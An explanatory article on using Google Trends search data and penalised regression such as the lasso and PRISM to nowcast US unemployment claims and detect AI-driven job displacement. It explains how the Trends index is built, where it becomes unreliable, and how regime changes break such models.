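# Tracking AI job displacement with web-search data, and where penalised regression fails when conditions change

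## What a search-based nowcast does and what AI displacement means

A nowcast estimates a figure for the current period before the official figure is published. Since 2009 economists have made nowcasts of US unemployment claims from the volume of Google searches for phrases such as "file for unemployment". They reason that people who have just lost a job look up how to claim benefits, and that these searches are visible some days before the government publishes its count of claims. The usual tool is a regression, an equation that estimates this week's claims by weighting this week's searches and the claims of past weeks. Recent versions use penalised regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients (the weights) so that the equation can include dozens of search phrases without a very long run of data.

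The same method might reveal job losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI) before official statistics do, using search data that are free, cover every state and arrive daily. But people who lose work to AI would have to search much as other jobless people did in the past, and an official series would have to record their job losses, because a regression needs a target to fit. Both conditions are doubtful, partly because of what the official series counts.

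### Initial claims and their timetable

Initial claims are the number of people who file a new claim for US unemployment insurance in a week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) defines an initial claim as one filed by an unemployed person after a separation from an employer, asking the state to determine whether they are eligible. The count therefore includes people whom the state later turns down.

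Anyone out of work may file for unemployment insurance. Under the usual rules, set out in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance*, claimants qualify only if they lost the job through no fault of their own and worked or earned enough during a "base period", which in most states is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim filed in December 2026, that period runs from July 2025 to June 2026, so a graduate who started a first job in July 2026 and lost it in December would have no earnings in that period. States also disregard freelance income when they assess a regular claim, according to *Common Questions*, a federal guide for claimants.

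Most unemployed people don't apply for unemployment insurance. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) reports that in 2022, 26% of unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied. The share was 37% among those who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, and about 8% among those aged 16 to 24. This isn't a problem for a nowcast of claims as long as the shares stay steady, but a measure of job loss based on claims will overrepresent older workers with a settled employment record.

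The week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the Department publishes the total at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on the following Thursday. An office worker who lost a job on Tuesday 2 September 2025 might have searched for the state unemployment office that evening and filed a claim on Wednesday. That claim would have counted towards the total for the week ending Saturday 6 September, which came out on Thursday 11 September. The total was 204,581 claims as filed, or 263,000 after seasonal adjustment, which removes regular variation within the year. This was an advance figure. States report again a week later, and the Department then revises the total, usually only slightly. The previous week's figure had just been revised from 237,000 to 236,000.

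A nowcast made once the week's searches are complete on Saturday night is therefore only a little over four days ahead of the Department's release. Daily data extend that lead slightly. In *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, Borup, Rapach and Schütte produced a sequence of estimates, some during the week and some ("backcasts") after it ended but before the release. Few people need the number four days early in a calm year, but many did in the spring of 2020.

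The most useful data for tracking AI's effects on jobs arrive much later than unemployment claims. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* gives a lag of four to six months for the Census Bureau's linked wage records, which follow individual workers from one employer to the next. A search signal that could anticipate those records would provide information months earlier, which is a much better reason to want one than anticipating claims.

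### Why searches might help, and the first results

*Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (Choi and Varian, 2012) argued that a person who becomes unemployed will search for things like "unemployment office", "unemployment claim", "jobs" or "resume". Google Trends turns such queries into a search index, a 0–100 measure of a query's share of all searches in a place and period. Job loss prompts the search, and *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (Yi, Ning and colleagues, 2021) builds its model on that relationship. The index can also rise for other reasons. An employed person who wants better pay also types "jobs", and a news story about layoffs sends readers with secure jobs to look up benefits. The Chicago Fed, a regional central bank, bases its case for the method on searches about how to file a claim. These filing searches signal job loss, but news-driven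 searches, made by people reacting to news or worry, can use exactly the same words.

Choi and Varian credit Ettredge and colleagues (2005) with the first published paper to find web searches useful for forecasting an economic statistic. Ettredge's group took 77 weeks of data from 2001 to 2003, added up the searches for six terms, including "job search", "resume" and the job site "monster.com", and compared their share of all searches with the monthly number of unemployed Americans. The association was positive and significant. But the group had too few months to test predictions on new data, and the searches were no longer significant once the equation included the previous month's unemployment. Any later model therefore has to be tested on whether searches add anything to what the series' own past provides. The standard benchmark is an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from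 its own past values only.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, and his colleague Hyunyoung Choi tested whether search data improves forecasts of initial claims for unemployment benefits. They chose this series because it turns early. According to the economist James Hamilton, recovery had begun within eight weeks of the peak in new claims in each of the previous six recessions. *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits* (Varian and Choi, 2009) reported that adding Google data to a model of past claims cut the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss, by 15.74% for forecasts one week ahead, measured on weeks not used to fit the model.

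Their 2012 paper, with a simpler model and two more years of data, is less flattering and more informative. The benchmark there comes out as

log(claims this week) = 0.25 + 0.98 × log(claims last week),

which is very close to guessing that nothing will change. To this Choi and Varian added two Google categories of searches, one on jobs and one on welfare and unemployment. The coefficient on the second was 0.0004, so a ten-point rise in that index raised the estimate of claims by about 0.4%. The average errors were as follows.

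| Period | Past claims only | With search data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test period, to July 2011 | 3.37% | 3.68% |
| Recession, December 2007 to June 2009 | 3.98% | 3.44% |
| Turning point, March to May 2009 | 3.06% | 2.40% |
| Turning point, December 2009 to February 2010 | 3.56% | 3.13% |
| Turning point, July 2010 | 5.13% | 5.10% |
| Turning point, January to May 2011 | 2.52% | 2.45% |

Over the whole period, adding search data made the forecasts about 9% worse on these figures (the paper's own text gives 5.95%), but during the recession it made them 13.6% better. This makes sense because when claims change slowly, last week's number is already a good forecast and the two extra predictors mostly add noise. Searches are more useful when claims change direction, since they provide current information when last week's number is out of date. The 2009 test ended when the recession was barely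 over, which probably explains part of its better score, although the earlier work also used more elaborate models.

The gains at turning points call for some caution. Choi and Varian picked the four episodes by looking back over the finished series, and search data barely improved the forecasts at two of them. The benchmark did better in the months right after the recession. A forecaster in mid-2009 could not yet tell whether the series was at a turning point, so knowing that searches help at turning points would have been of limited use.

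### What counts as AI displacement

AI displacement means jobs lost, or never offered, because AI does the work. Employers can reduce staffing in several ways that leave very different traces, so the definition covers jobs never offered as well as jobs lost.

The clearest form of AI displacement is the layoff. Suppose a company gives its customer enquiries to a chatbot and dismisses half of its support staff. The dismissed workers have recent earnings and lost their jobs through no fault of their own, so many of them can claim unemployment benefits, and some will search online for how to apply. A search-based nowcast suits this case, although nothing in a claim identifies AI as the cause.

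An employer can also cut jobs without laying anyone off, by waiting for someone to retire or resign, giving the work to software and leaving the vacancy unfilled. The person who left did not lose a job to AI, and the person who would have been hired never hears of the job, so nobody files for unemployment benefits or has a reason to search online. According to Equitable Growth, no single data source can reliably identify when firms are reducing jobs through attrition.

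Reduced entry-level hiring is a similar case, except that the people affected know they are out of work. If a firm that used to hire twenty graduates a year hires eight, the twelve it would have hired may search for jobs for months. With no base-period earnings, they have little reason to look up unemployment benefits. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, describes firms holding junior headcount flat while adding experienced workers, and reports that this trend is invisible in jobless claims and official separations data.

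Shorter hours are a borderline case, because the worker keeps the job but has less work. Some states run work-sharing schemes that pay part of a benefit when an employer cuts hours, but these made up only about 26,000 of the 1.9 million weeks of benefit that people claimed in the week ending 23 August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Freelancers who lose clients to AI also lose income, usually without a regular unemployment claim.

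Unemployment claims can be low even when hiring is weak, so a perfect nowcast of claims would not have shown the higher unemployment among recent graduates in 2026. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported on 3 December that weekly claims had fallen to 181,000, with a four-week average of 194,000, in what economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports that recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June, against 4.1% for all workers, and that economists dispute how much of the gap is due to AI.

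A direct count of AI displacement would be a better target for a search model. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, would require certain employers to disclose AI's effects on their workforce every quarter. According to the National Law Review, they would report layoffs caused by AI separately from positions left unfilled because of it. Without such data, a search model has to fit initial unemployment claims or the unemployment rate, which don't separate AI from other causes of job loss.

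### Four kinds of regime change

Any regression of this sort works only while the past link between searching and claiming holds. A regime change is a lasting change in the relation between predictors and target, or in what either of them measures. There are four distinct kinds, which an ice-cream kiosk can illustrate. Suppose its owner uses three summers of records to predict each day's sales from the temperature on an outdoor thermometer.

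Predictors can move outside the range of the data used to fit the model. Suppose a seller's records cover days between 15 and 28 degrees, and then the temperature reaches 41. Extending the fitted line to that temperature gives an enormous stock order, but customers stay indoors. The forecast can fail this way even if people's tastes haven't changed, because the records contain no information about such heat.

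Coefficients can change. If a rival opens across the road, an ice cream shop might sell half as many cones on a 25-degree day as it used to. The temperature and sales data are still accurate, but the coefficient that links them is out of date. Yi and colleagues expect this in search data because people's search habits and the search engine itself keep changing. They refit their equation every week to account for this, using a rolling window of the most recent 156 weeks.

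The relationship between a search index and job losses can change. The index can rise without any new job losses if people start searching for "unemployment" because they have read an alarming article about AI. It can also miss job losses if people who lose their jobs ask a chatbot instead of searching Google.

Finally, the target can change meaning. If the owner starts ringing up coffee on the same till, recorded sales rise even though nobody is eating more ice cream. Initial claims can change meaning in the same way when the rules or the filers change. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that, during the COVID-19 outbreak, federal law let states pay benefits to people who were in quarantine or had left work because of the risk of infection. A claim therefore no longer had to mean a layoff.

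A much shorter episode occurred in the week of September 2025 used as the example above. The total of 263,000 was the highest since October 2021, and it alarmed the financial markets. Filings in Texas had nearly doubled in a week, from 16,604 to 31,908, while in the rest of the country, before seasonal adjustment, they had fallen by about 7,400. Axios' *Fraudulent Texas unemployment filings caused national spike* (2025) reported that the state's labour office blamed attempts at identity fraud. A search-based nowcast that missed the spike would have scored badly that week even though it was right about layoffs. In its *Texas Leading Index*, the Dallas Fed manually replaced the affected weeks with an average of the weeks before and after. A model that refits automatically every Thursday has no such safeguard, so its coefficients would have shifted to fit thousands of claims that did not come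 from lost jobs.

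## How the Google Trends index is made and what it distorts

Google does not publish how many people search for "file for unemployment", so nowcasters have to use the Google Trends index. Google turns searches into this index in several steps, some of which can hide a change in job losses or falsely suggest one.

### From searches to a number

According to its help page, Google first excludes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, queries with apostrophes and other special characters, and internal searches made by its products AI Mode and AI Overviews. Excluding repeats helps with nowcasting job losses, because someone who has lost one job may look up the claims website several times in an evening.

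Google then draws a random sample, because processing the full record of billions of searches a day would take too long. Google does not disclose the sample's size, but Borup and colleagues put it at about 1% of searches. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, who reviewed 360 studies in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, say they emailed Google about the sampling and got no reply.

Within the sample, Google counts the searches that match the query and divides them by all searches from the same place and period. It sets the highest share in the download to 100, scales the other shares in proportion and rounds them to whole numbers. For week t:

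share(t) = matching searches in week t / all searches in week t

index(t) = 100 × share(t) / highest share in the download, rounded

The division corrects for the growth in Google's traffic since 2004, but it also means that the index can fall while more people search. Suppose that weekly unemployment queries in a state rise from 2,000 to 3,000 over some years, while all searches double from 1 million to 2 million. The share falls from 0.20% to 0.15%, and the index from 100 to 75. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends*, a training page for journalists, warns readers about this. Initial claims are a count, but the index is a share, so the link between them drifts whenever the volume of other searches rises or falls.

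Scaling to the peak has a different effect. A new peak lowers the earlier values, even though the search counts for those periods haven't changed. *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, Hal Varian's reply to a critic of his work, gives an example. Two periods with 1,000 and 2,000 searches get the values 50 and 100. If a third period has 3,000 searches, the series becomes 33, 67 and 100. The ratio between the first two values stays the same, apart from rounding.

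Rounding does little harm in that example, but it can do a lot after a crisis. Suppose searches peak at 25 times their normal level during a crisis. The peak gets 100 and normal weeks get 4. A later rise of 10% brings the true value to 4.4, which Google rounds to 4, hiding the rise. A rise of 12.5% brings it to 4.5, which Google rounds to 5, so it looks like a rise of 25%. In Choi and Varian's test, a forecast of almost no change missed weekly claims by only 3.37% on average. If searches move roughly in proportion to claims, an index this coarse would miss most ordinary weekly changes.

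Downloading the quiet years separately avoids this problem, because the highest week in those years then sets the scale. A five-year download made in December 2026 leaves out the spring of 2020 anyway, because it starts in December 2021. But to model both periods, a researcher then has to join two series with different scales.

### Search terms and topics

Google Trends users can look up either a search term or a topic. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that a term covers every search containing its words, in any order and with other words around them. The term "unemployment" therefore includes both "unemployment rate" and "how to file for unemployment". A topic is Google's own grouping of searches on one subject, across spellings and languages. In an example from Myburgh's (2022) *Infodemiologists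 Beware*, the topic "water" includes the typing error "watre" and the Chinese word for water.

It seems doubtful that topics are more reliable than search terms for tracking job loss, although Google's guidance says they generally are. A topic on unemployment benefits would include searches in Spanish and misspelled searches, but Google decides what belongs in it, and it would probably mix searches about filing with searches prompted by news. A narrow term such as "file for unemployment" is more closely tied to claiming, but fewer searches match it. Borup and colleagues cite earlier work on employment growth in which adding or removing a plural "s" noticeably changed how well a query predicted, so they gave their model many near-duplicates and used the regression to select among them.

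### Why two downloads of the same series differ

A Google Trends series downloaded on Monday and again on Tuesday will show different numbers for the same past weeks. According to Djorno and colleagues, Google stores its answer to a query for the day, then draws a new sample at midnight UTC. In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech give a toy example in which a term's index over three periods should have been 67, 100 and 67 but comes out as 0, 100 and 33, because the sample happened to contain few of the matching searches.

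The size of the sampling error depends on how many matching searches the sample contains. As a rule of thumb, the typical error in a count is about the square root of the count. If a week's sample holds 200 matching searches, the typical error is about 14, or 7%. With 20 matching searches, it is about 4.5, or 22%. Every other value in the series is a percentage of the peak, so a sampling error that inflates the peak week lowers all the other values.

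Cebrián and Domenech simulated terms at these two levels of popularity. For the common term, the average of ten downloads had a correlation of 0.997 with the true series. For the rare term, even the average of 20 downloads had a lower correlation. The first two rows below show measurements of real noise that they collected from other studies. The other rows come from *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, for which Medeiros and Pires (2021) repeatedly downloaded the same ten years of data for "GDP Growth".

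| Query | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "jobs" | 24 single downloads | at least 0.99 |
| Austrian cities | 6 single downloads | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| "GDP Growth", United States | 3 single downloads | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| "GDP Growth", Brazil | 3 single downloads | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| "GDP Growth", United States | averages of 7 downloads | 0.95 |
| "GDP Growth", Brazil | averages of 7 downloads | 0.92 |

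So noise hardly matters for "jobs" but could make the data for a rarely used phrase unusable, and many phrases specific to AI are rare. *Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020) found that the noise can also be substantial for US states, which is a problem for tracking local layoffs.

Medeiros and Pires also tested how the noise affects the lasso, a penalised regression that selects predictors by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. They built artificial target series from five of 20 search terms, then ran the lasso on other downloads of the same terms to see whether it selected those five. In the hardest American case, it selected 51% of the variables correctly from single downloads and 65% from averages of seven downloads. A search term can therefore drop out of a fitted model because of the day someone downloaded its data.

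Averaging also improves nowcasts. When Medeiros and Pires estimated Brazil's daily cases of severe acute respiratory illness in 2020, the typical error was 889 cases with averaged data, compared with an average of 1,058 across single downloads and 1,341 for the worst one. For deaths, one of the eight single downloads did better than the averaged data, but nobody could have known in advance which one would. Published results can also depend on which sample the researchers happened to download. *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies* (2023) repeated four published analyses on 130 fresh samples each, and the results ranged from slightly to significantly different. Hölzl and colleagues found that in the large majority of studies, researchers never considered whether their data were stable across samples.

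Averaging is harder in real time because a forecaster who waits for a new sample each day gets only about five between Saturday night and Thursday's release of the claims figure. Borup and colleagues found that the values also vary with the IP address of the request, and they averaged ten requests for each period. Cebrián and Domenech point out that averaging narrows the range of values. In their simulation, the rare term ranged from 18 to 100 in a single download but only from 27.1 to 81.3 in the average of 20, because the chance peaks and troughs cancelled out. A forecaster who fits a model to averaged history and then enters one new download therefore mixes two scales and will tend to exaggerate both highs and lows.

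### Joining downloads into a long series

*Changes in digital healthcare search behavior* explains that the Trends website offers daily data only for spans of less than nine months, and weekly data for spans between nine months and five years. Longer spans come as monthly data. A single download therefore cannot provide weekly searches for both the 2008–2009 recession and the COVID-19 shock, and each download is scaled to its own peak.

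To get daily data from January 2005 to August 2020, Borup and colleagues downloaded seven-month blocks, each overlapping the next by one month. They used the overlap to put neighbouring blocks on the same scale. In their example, one download has values of 90 and 99 for periods 1 and 2, and another has 85 and 76 for periods 2 and 3. Period 2 appears in both, so they multiply the first download by 85/99, or about 0.86. This changes the 90 to 77.27 and the 99 to 85, so the joined series is 77.27, 85 and 76.

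Each block adds six new months, so covering more than 15 years takes about 30 joins. Every join uses a ratio of two noisy numbers, and the errors build up. If each ratio were wrong by a random 2%, the level of the earliest data relative to the latest would typically be off by about 11%. Borup and colleagues reduced this error by comparing averages over a whole month and over ten downloads. Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021) warn in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends* that daily data also fail to capture long-run trends, and they provide software that makes daily series agree with Google's weekly and monthly ones.

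A smaller flaw in daily data is that Google defines days by UTC for spans of 30 days or more. A search made in New York after 7 p.m. on a Saturday in winter therefore counts towards Sunday, which belongs to the next claims week.

Other researchers avoid joining separate downloads. Yi and colleagues download a new five-year series every week and use it both to fit their equation and to make the estimate, so all the data are on one scale. Their three-year rolling window fits within that series. But this limits the model to recent data and makes a long test harder to run. Li, Ahani and colleagues (2021), in *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts*, also studied unemployment claims and had to split their work into four overlapping periods because the scale differed in each five-year range.

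### Zeros and phrases with no history

To protect privacy, Google shows a 0 whenever too few people search for a term, and it keeps the threshold secret. A 0 can therefore mean that nobody searched or that a few hundred people did. These zeros rule out many candidate predictors. Borup and colleagues began with 270 phrases about unemployment and kept 103 after dropping those with zeros on more than 5% of days.

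Djorno and colleagues had the same problem, but worse, with flu searches. Of their 28,580 national and state series, only 814 had zeros in 30% of weeks or fewer. They discarded about two-thirds of the series and made much of the rest usable by combining terms with a "+", which makes Google count searches for any of them. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks. The combined query had zeros in 40% of weeks, compared with 60% if the three separate series were added up, because Google applies its threshold to the combined count. The raw search data made national forecasts of flu hospitalisations worse than using no search data, but after further smoothing and removal of trends, the search data improved them by 58%.

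A phrase such as "AI took my job" starts out as a run of zeros in the index. A regression estimates a coefficient from how a predictor and claims moved together in the past, and a predictor that was always zero provides no such information. Any coefficient would fit the past equally well, so the penalty sets it to zero, and the estimate does not respond when people begin to use the phrase. Refitting each week helps only slowly. After two months, a 156-week window contains about eight weeks with usable values, all from the same episode. If claims fell during those weeks for an unrelated reason, the coefficient could become negative, and more searches for "AI took my job" would then lower the estimate of claims.

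The scale is also confusing because the phrase's highest week gets 100 however few searches there were. The first movements in the index may be random noise. Google now states on its help page that it adds random noise to protect privacy, that the noise is most noticeable for queries with little or no search interest, and that users should not read one-off spikes as real activity. Earlier copies of the page lack this passage.

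Combining "AI took my job" with "replaced by AI" and similar phrases would get the total over the threshold sooner, but there would still be no past wave of AI displacement from which to estimate a coefficient. A forecaster could borrow the coefficient of an older phrase, such as "laid off", but would have no data to check that choice. Careful testing makes this lack of history more visible, because a list of phrases chosen without hindsight cannot include words that people started using later. Borup and colleagues, for example, chose their phrases using only data up to the end of 2014.

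### Google's changes to the data

Google notes on its charts that an improvement to how it assigns searches to places applies from 2011, and that improvements to how it collects data apply from January 2016 and January 2022. The notes give no further detail. Myburgh could measure the 2022 change because he happened to have downloaded data shortly before it. He used a restricted version of the service for health researchers. Google had emailed that version's users that it would use a more comprehensive sample for all data from 1 January 2022.

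Myburgh compared Google Trends data for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded in June 2022 and again in July, after the change. The typical correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but 0.26 for the first months of 2022, where the new values were mostly higher. He had only one download from before the change, and only about 20 weeks of data for 2022 compared with a full year for each of the others, but ordinary sampling noise is very unlikely to explain so large a drop. In a model fitted on data from before 2022, part of that increase would have counted as more people searching.

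Google does not note every change it makes to Trends. Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024 and stayed high. They suspect another update by Google.

Economists disagree about how much such changes matter for unemployment searches. In October 2016, the economist Simon van Norden tried to reproduce the search series that Choi and Varian had used. He reports in *Big Data and Fake Forecasts* that after he filtered the data as they had, his version was essentially uncorrelated with theirs. He guessed that Google had begun to remove slow movements such as those of the business cycle. Varian replied by plotting the 2011 and 2017 downloads of the welfare and unemployment series together. One was close to a stretched and shifted copy of the other, and both showed the jump at the start of the recession, which counts against van Norden's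 guess. But Varian compared the series before filtering, when the seasonal pattern and the recession dominate, and he left the jobs series for readers to check. The large swings seem to persist from one download to another. It is less clear whether the smaller movements do, and in calm periods a nowcast depends on them.

### The Trends API

In July 2025, Google announced a test version of a Trends API that would solve some of these problems (Google, 2025). The API lets programs request data directly and keeps the same scale across requests, so users can add new weeks to an old series or compare dozens of terms without joining separate results. It offers daily, weekly, monthly and yearly figures for regions and sub-regions. The values still measure relative interest rather than the number of searches.

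Google's current page still describes the API as an alpha that developers must apply to use, with priority for those who have a definite use and can start soon. The data run up to two days before the request, so a forecaster would have Saturday's searches on Monday, three days before the claims release. Borup and colleagues report a maximum delay of 36 hours for the website, only slightly shorter.

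The bigger limitation for a model of job losses is that the API covers only the latest 1,800 days. In early December 2026, that reaches back to the last day of 2021. Nearly all of the data therefore come from after the 2022 change in collection, which makes them more consistent, but they include neither the 2008–2009 recession nor the pandemic. Users can build a longer record over time by saving their downloads, but even the first testers, in the summer of 2025, could go back only to August 2020, several months after unemployment claims had peaked.

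## How penalised regression turns searches into an estimate of claims

Ordinary regression chooses a nowcast's coefficients to minimise the squared errors over past weeks. This works with two search series and several hundred weeks, as in Choi and Varian's 2012 test, but fails when there are more search terms than weeks. Scott and Varian (2013), in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, call this the "fat regression" problem. They had 151 candidate categories of Google searches and only 100 months of data on consumer sentiment.

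### Why ordinary regression fails

Suppose a forecaster has only one past week to learn from. Claims rose by 10,000 that week, and the indices for "file for unemployment" and "unemployment office" each rose by 5 points. Many pairs of coefficients fit that week's data perfectly. This week, the first index rises by 5 points and the second by 4.

| Claims per point, "file for unemployment" | Claims per point, "unemployment office" | Fitted rise last week | Estimated rise this week |
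|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 101,000 | −99,000 | 10,000 | 109,000 |

The third pair is absurd, but ordinary regression cannot rule it out, because all three have an error of zero on the past data.

Having more weeks of data than search terms makes the answer unique, but it can still be unreliable. The University of Helsinki course notes *HDS6 penalized regression* point out that when predictors move together, a large positive coefficient on one can cancel a large negative coefficient on another. Small chance variations in the data then determine how large both become.

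A regression with many predictors can also fit well by chance. PRISM, Yi and colleagues' model for unemployment claims, has 129 predictors and 156 weeks of data. If all 129 predictors were random numbers, an ordinary regression would still explain, on average, 129/155 or 83% of the variation in claims over those weeks, but it would be useless for predicting claims the week after.

### The lasso and the elastic net

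The lasso's penalty for large coefficients is the sum of their absolute values. In the form that glmnet, a free software package for such models, uses, the lasso picks the constant b₀ and the coefficients b₁ to bₚ that minimise

(1/2N) × Σ (yₜ − b₀ − b₁x₁,ₜ − … − bₚxₚ,ₜ)² + λ × (|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

Here yₜ is claims in week t, the x's are the search indices and any other predictors, N is the number of weeks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary regression, while a high enough λ makes every coefficient zero, so the estimate is the average of past claims. In the example above, the absolute coefficients add up to 2,000 for the first two pairs and 200,000 for the third, so even a small penalty eliminates the third.

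The software first standardises each predictor, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats a busy search term and a rare one alike. For a single standardised predictor, the lasso's answer follows from the unpenalised slope by a "soft-threshold" rule:

lasso slope = unpenalised slope moved towards zero by λ, or zero if it is smaller than λ

Suppose searches and claims are both standardised and the unpenalised slope is 0.15, so a rise of one standard deviation in searches goes with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in claims. A penalty of 0.10 shrinks the slope to 0.05, because the regression minimises the sum of lost fit and penalty. Apart from a constant, that sum is half the squared distance between the slope b and 0.15, plus 0.10 × |b|. The sum is 0.015 at a slope of 0.15, where all of it is penalty, and 0.01125 at a slope of zero, where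 all of it is lost fit. It reaches its minimum, 0.010, at a slope of 0.05. If claims have a standard deviation of 50,000, the penalty reduces the estimated rise in claims from 7,500 to 2,500 for the same rise in searches.

With many predictors, glmnet applies the rule to one coefficient at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until they converge. The threshold equals λ only because of the 1/2N at the front of the formula. Yi and colleagues use 1/N instead, which makes the threshold λ/2, so values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable.

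Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared coefficients. The elastic net mixes the two penalties:

λ × [m × Σ|b| + (1 − m) × Σb²/2]

Setting m to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression. The table shows how each affects a single standardised slope when λ is 0.10.

| Unpenalised slope | Lasso | Elastic net, m = 0.5 | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
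| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

Ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion and never removes a predictor. The lasso subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, which removes weak predictors and changes strong ones little. This suits a list of search terms that are probably mostly noise. But the lasso also shrinks the coefficients of terms that do track claims, so it tends to understate how much claims rise when searches do.

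### Near-identical queries

The lasso gives no good basis for choosing between the first two pairs of coefficients in the example above, because both have the same total.

If two search series were identical, both pairs would also fit equally well, and the lasso would have no unique solution, as Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. Real series are never quite identical, so the software returns one answer, but which term gets the coefficient depends on tiny differences between the series, some of which are sampling noise in the download.

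Ridge regression, by contrast, penalises squared coefficients, so it splits the coefficient equally between identical search terms. With coefficients in thousands, 2 on one term and 0 on the other give a sum of squares of 2² + 0² = 4, while 1 on each gives 1² + 1² = 2. The elastic net also splits the coefficient equally, which is why Zou and Hastie proposed it.

PRISM's search terms include "ny unemployment", "nys unemployment" and "new york unemployment". As long as the three move together, the estimate is nearly the same whichever one the lasso keeps, so the selected terms are not necessarily the searches that matter most. The choice matters when they stop moving together, for example if New Yorkers come to prefer one phrase.

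### Setting the penalty

Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on weeks left out of the fit. *PRISM function*, the code that Yi and colleagues released, divides the 156 weeks into ten groups. For each candidate λ, it fits the lasso to nine groups and predicts the tenth, repeats this until it has predicted every group, and averages the squared errors.

Researchers can choose the penalty with the lowest average error or use the one-standard-error rule, which picks the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In an example in the glmnet guide, a penalty of 0.076 gives the lowest error, 1.063, with a standard error of 0.114. The largest penalty with an error below about 1.177 is 0.145, which has an error of 1.164 and keeps eight predictors instead of nine. Yi and colleagues write that they minimised the cross-validated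 error, but their released code predicts with the larger penalty allowed by the one-standard-error rule, which shrinks the coefficients more than the method the paper describes.

The software assigns weeks to cross-validation groups at random, so most of the omitted weeks have neighbours on both sides that remain in the fit, which makes them easier to predict than a week beyond all the data. The chosen penalty also depends on what happened in the window. After three calm years in which searches added little information beyond past claims, cross-validation will tend to favour small search coefficients, although a forecaster may soon need larger ones.

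### Inside PRISM

PRISM stands for Penalized Regression with Inferred Seasonality Module. It has two stages, and the forecaster repeats both every week.

The first stage separates claims into a seasonal part and the rest, because PRISM predicts claims as filed, which swing widely within the year. In the September 2025 week described earlier, the count as filed was about 58,000 below the seasonally adjusted total. PRISM makes its own adjustment from the latest 700 weeks of claims, more than 13 years, using a method called STL. STL smooths the series to find the trend, subtracts the trend, then smooths the values for the same time of year across years to find the seasonal pattern. It repeats these steps and gives less weight to outlying weeks. For a nowcast made in December 2026, the 700 weeks go back to mid-2013 and so include the spring of 2020.

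The second stage is the regression. Write z for claims without the seasonal part, γ for the seasonal part and xᵢ for the index of search term i. The estimate for week t is

ŷ(t) = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ z(t−j) + Σⱼ δⱼ γ(t−j) + Σᵢ βᵢ xᵢ(t)

where j runs from 1 to 52 and i from 1 to 25. The equation therefore contains a year of past adjusted claims, a year of past seasonal values and this week's searches. The seasonal value from 52 weeks ago is a good guide to what the current week usually looks like. To fit the equation to a past week, Yi and colleagues use the seasonal split as it would have looked at the time, so later data do not leak into the test.

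The 25 terms are those Google Trends listed on 11 January 2018 as most closely correlated with "unemployment". Twelve are general, such as "unemployment office" and "file unemployment", and 13 include the name of a state. They overlap heavily, since the term "unemployment" already covers searches for 23 of the others. The list also mixes searches about filing a claim with searches prompted by news, such as "unemployment rate", which someone about to claim benefits has little reason to look up. It has no terms about layoffs or severance pay.

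Yi and colleagues justify the equation by assuming that this week's claims determine this week's searches, up to random noise, and then working out what the searches imply about claims. The result is an average of the estimates from past claims and from searches, with more weight on the more precise source. Suppose past claims point to 220,000 with a typical error of 10,000, and searches alone point to 250,000 with a typical error of 20,000. Weights are proportional to one over the squared error, so past claims count four times as much and the combined estimate is 226,000. PRISM relies on the regression to find coefficients that weight the sources this way, rather than calculating the weights directly.

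To find them, PRISM minimises

(1/156) × Σ 0.985^(t−τ) × [y(τ) − ŷ(τ)]² + λ × (Σ|αⱼ| + Σ|δⱼ| + Σ|βᵢ|)

where τ runs over the 156 weeks before week t. The original formula allows separate penalties for past claims and for searches. Yi and colleagues tried this, found no improvement and used one penalty for both. Nothing in their code stops a search term from getting a negative coefficient, although glmnet has an option that would prevent it.

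The factor 0.985^(t−τ) reduces an observation's weight by 1.5% for each week of age. Weights halve about every 46 weeks, so the latest year carries 60% of the total weight and the oldest year about 12%. The newest four weeks carry about 6.5%. If the relation between searches and claims changed suddenly, data from after the change would take about 40 weeks to make up half the total weight.

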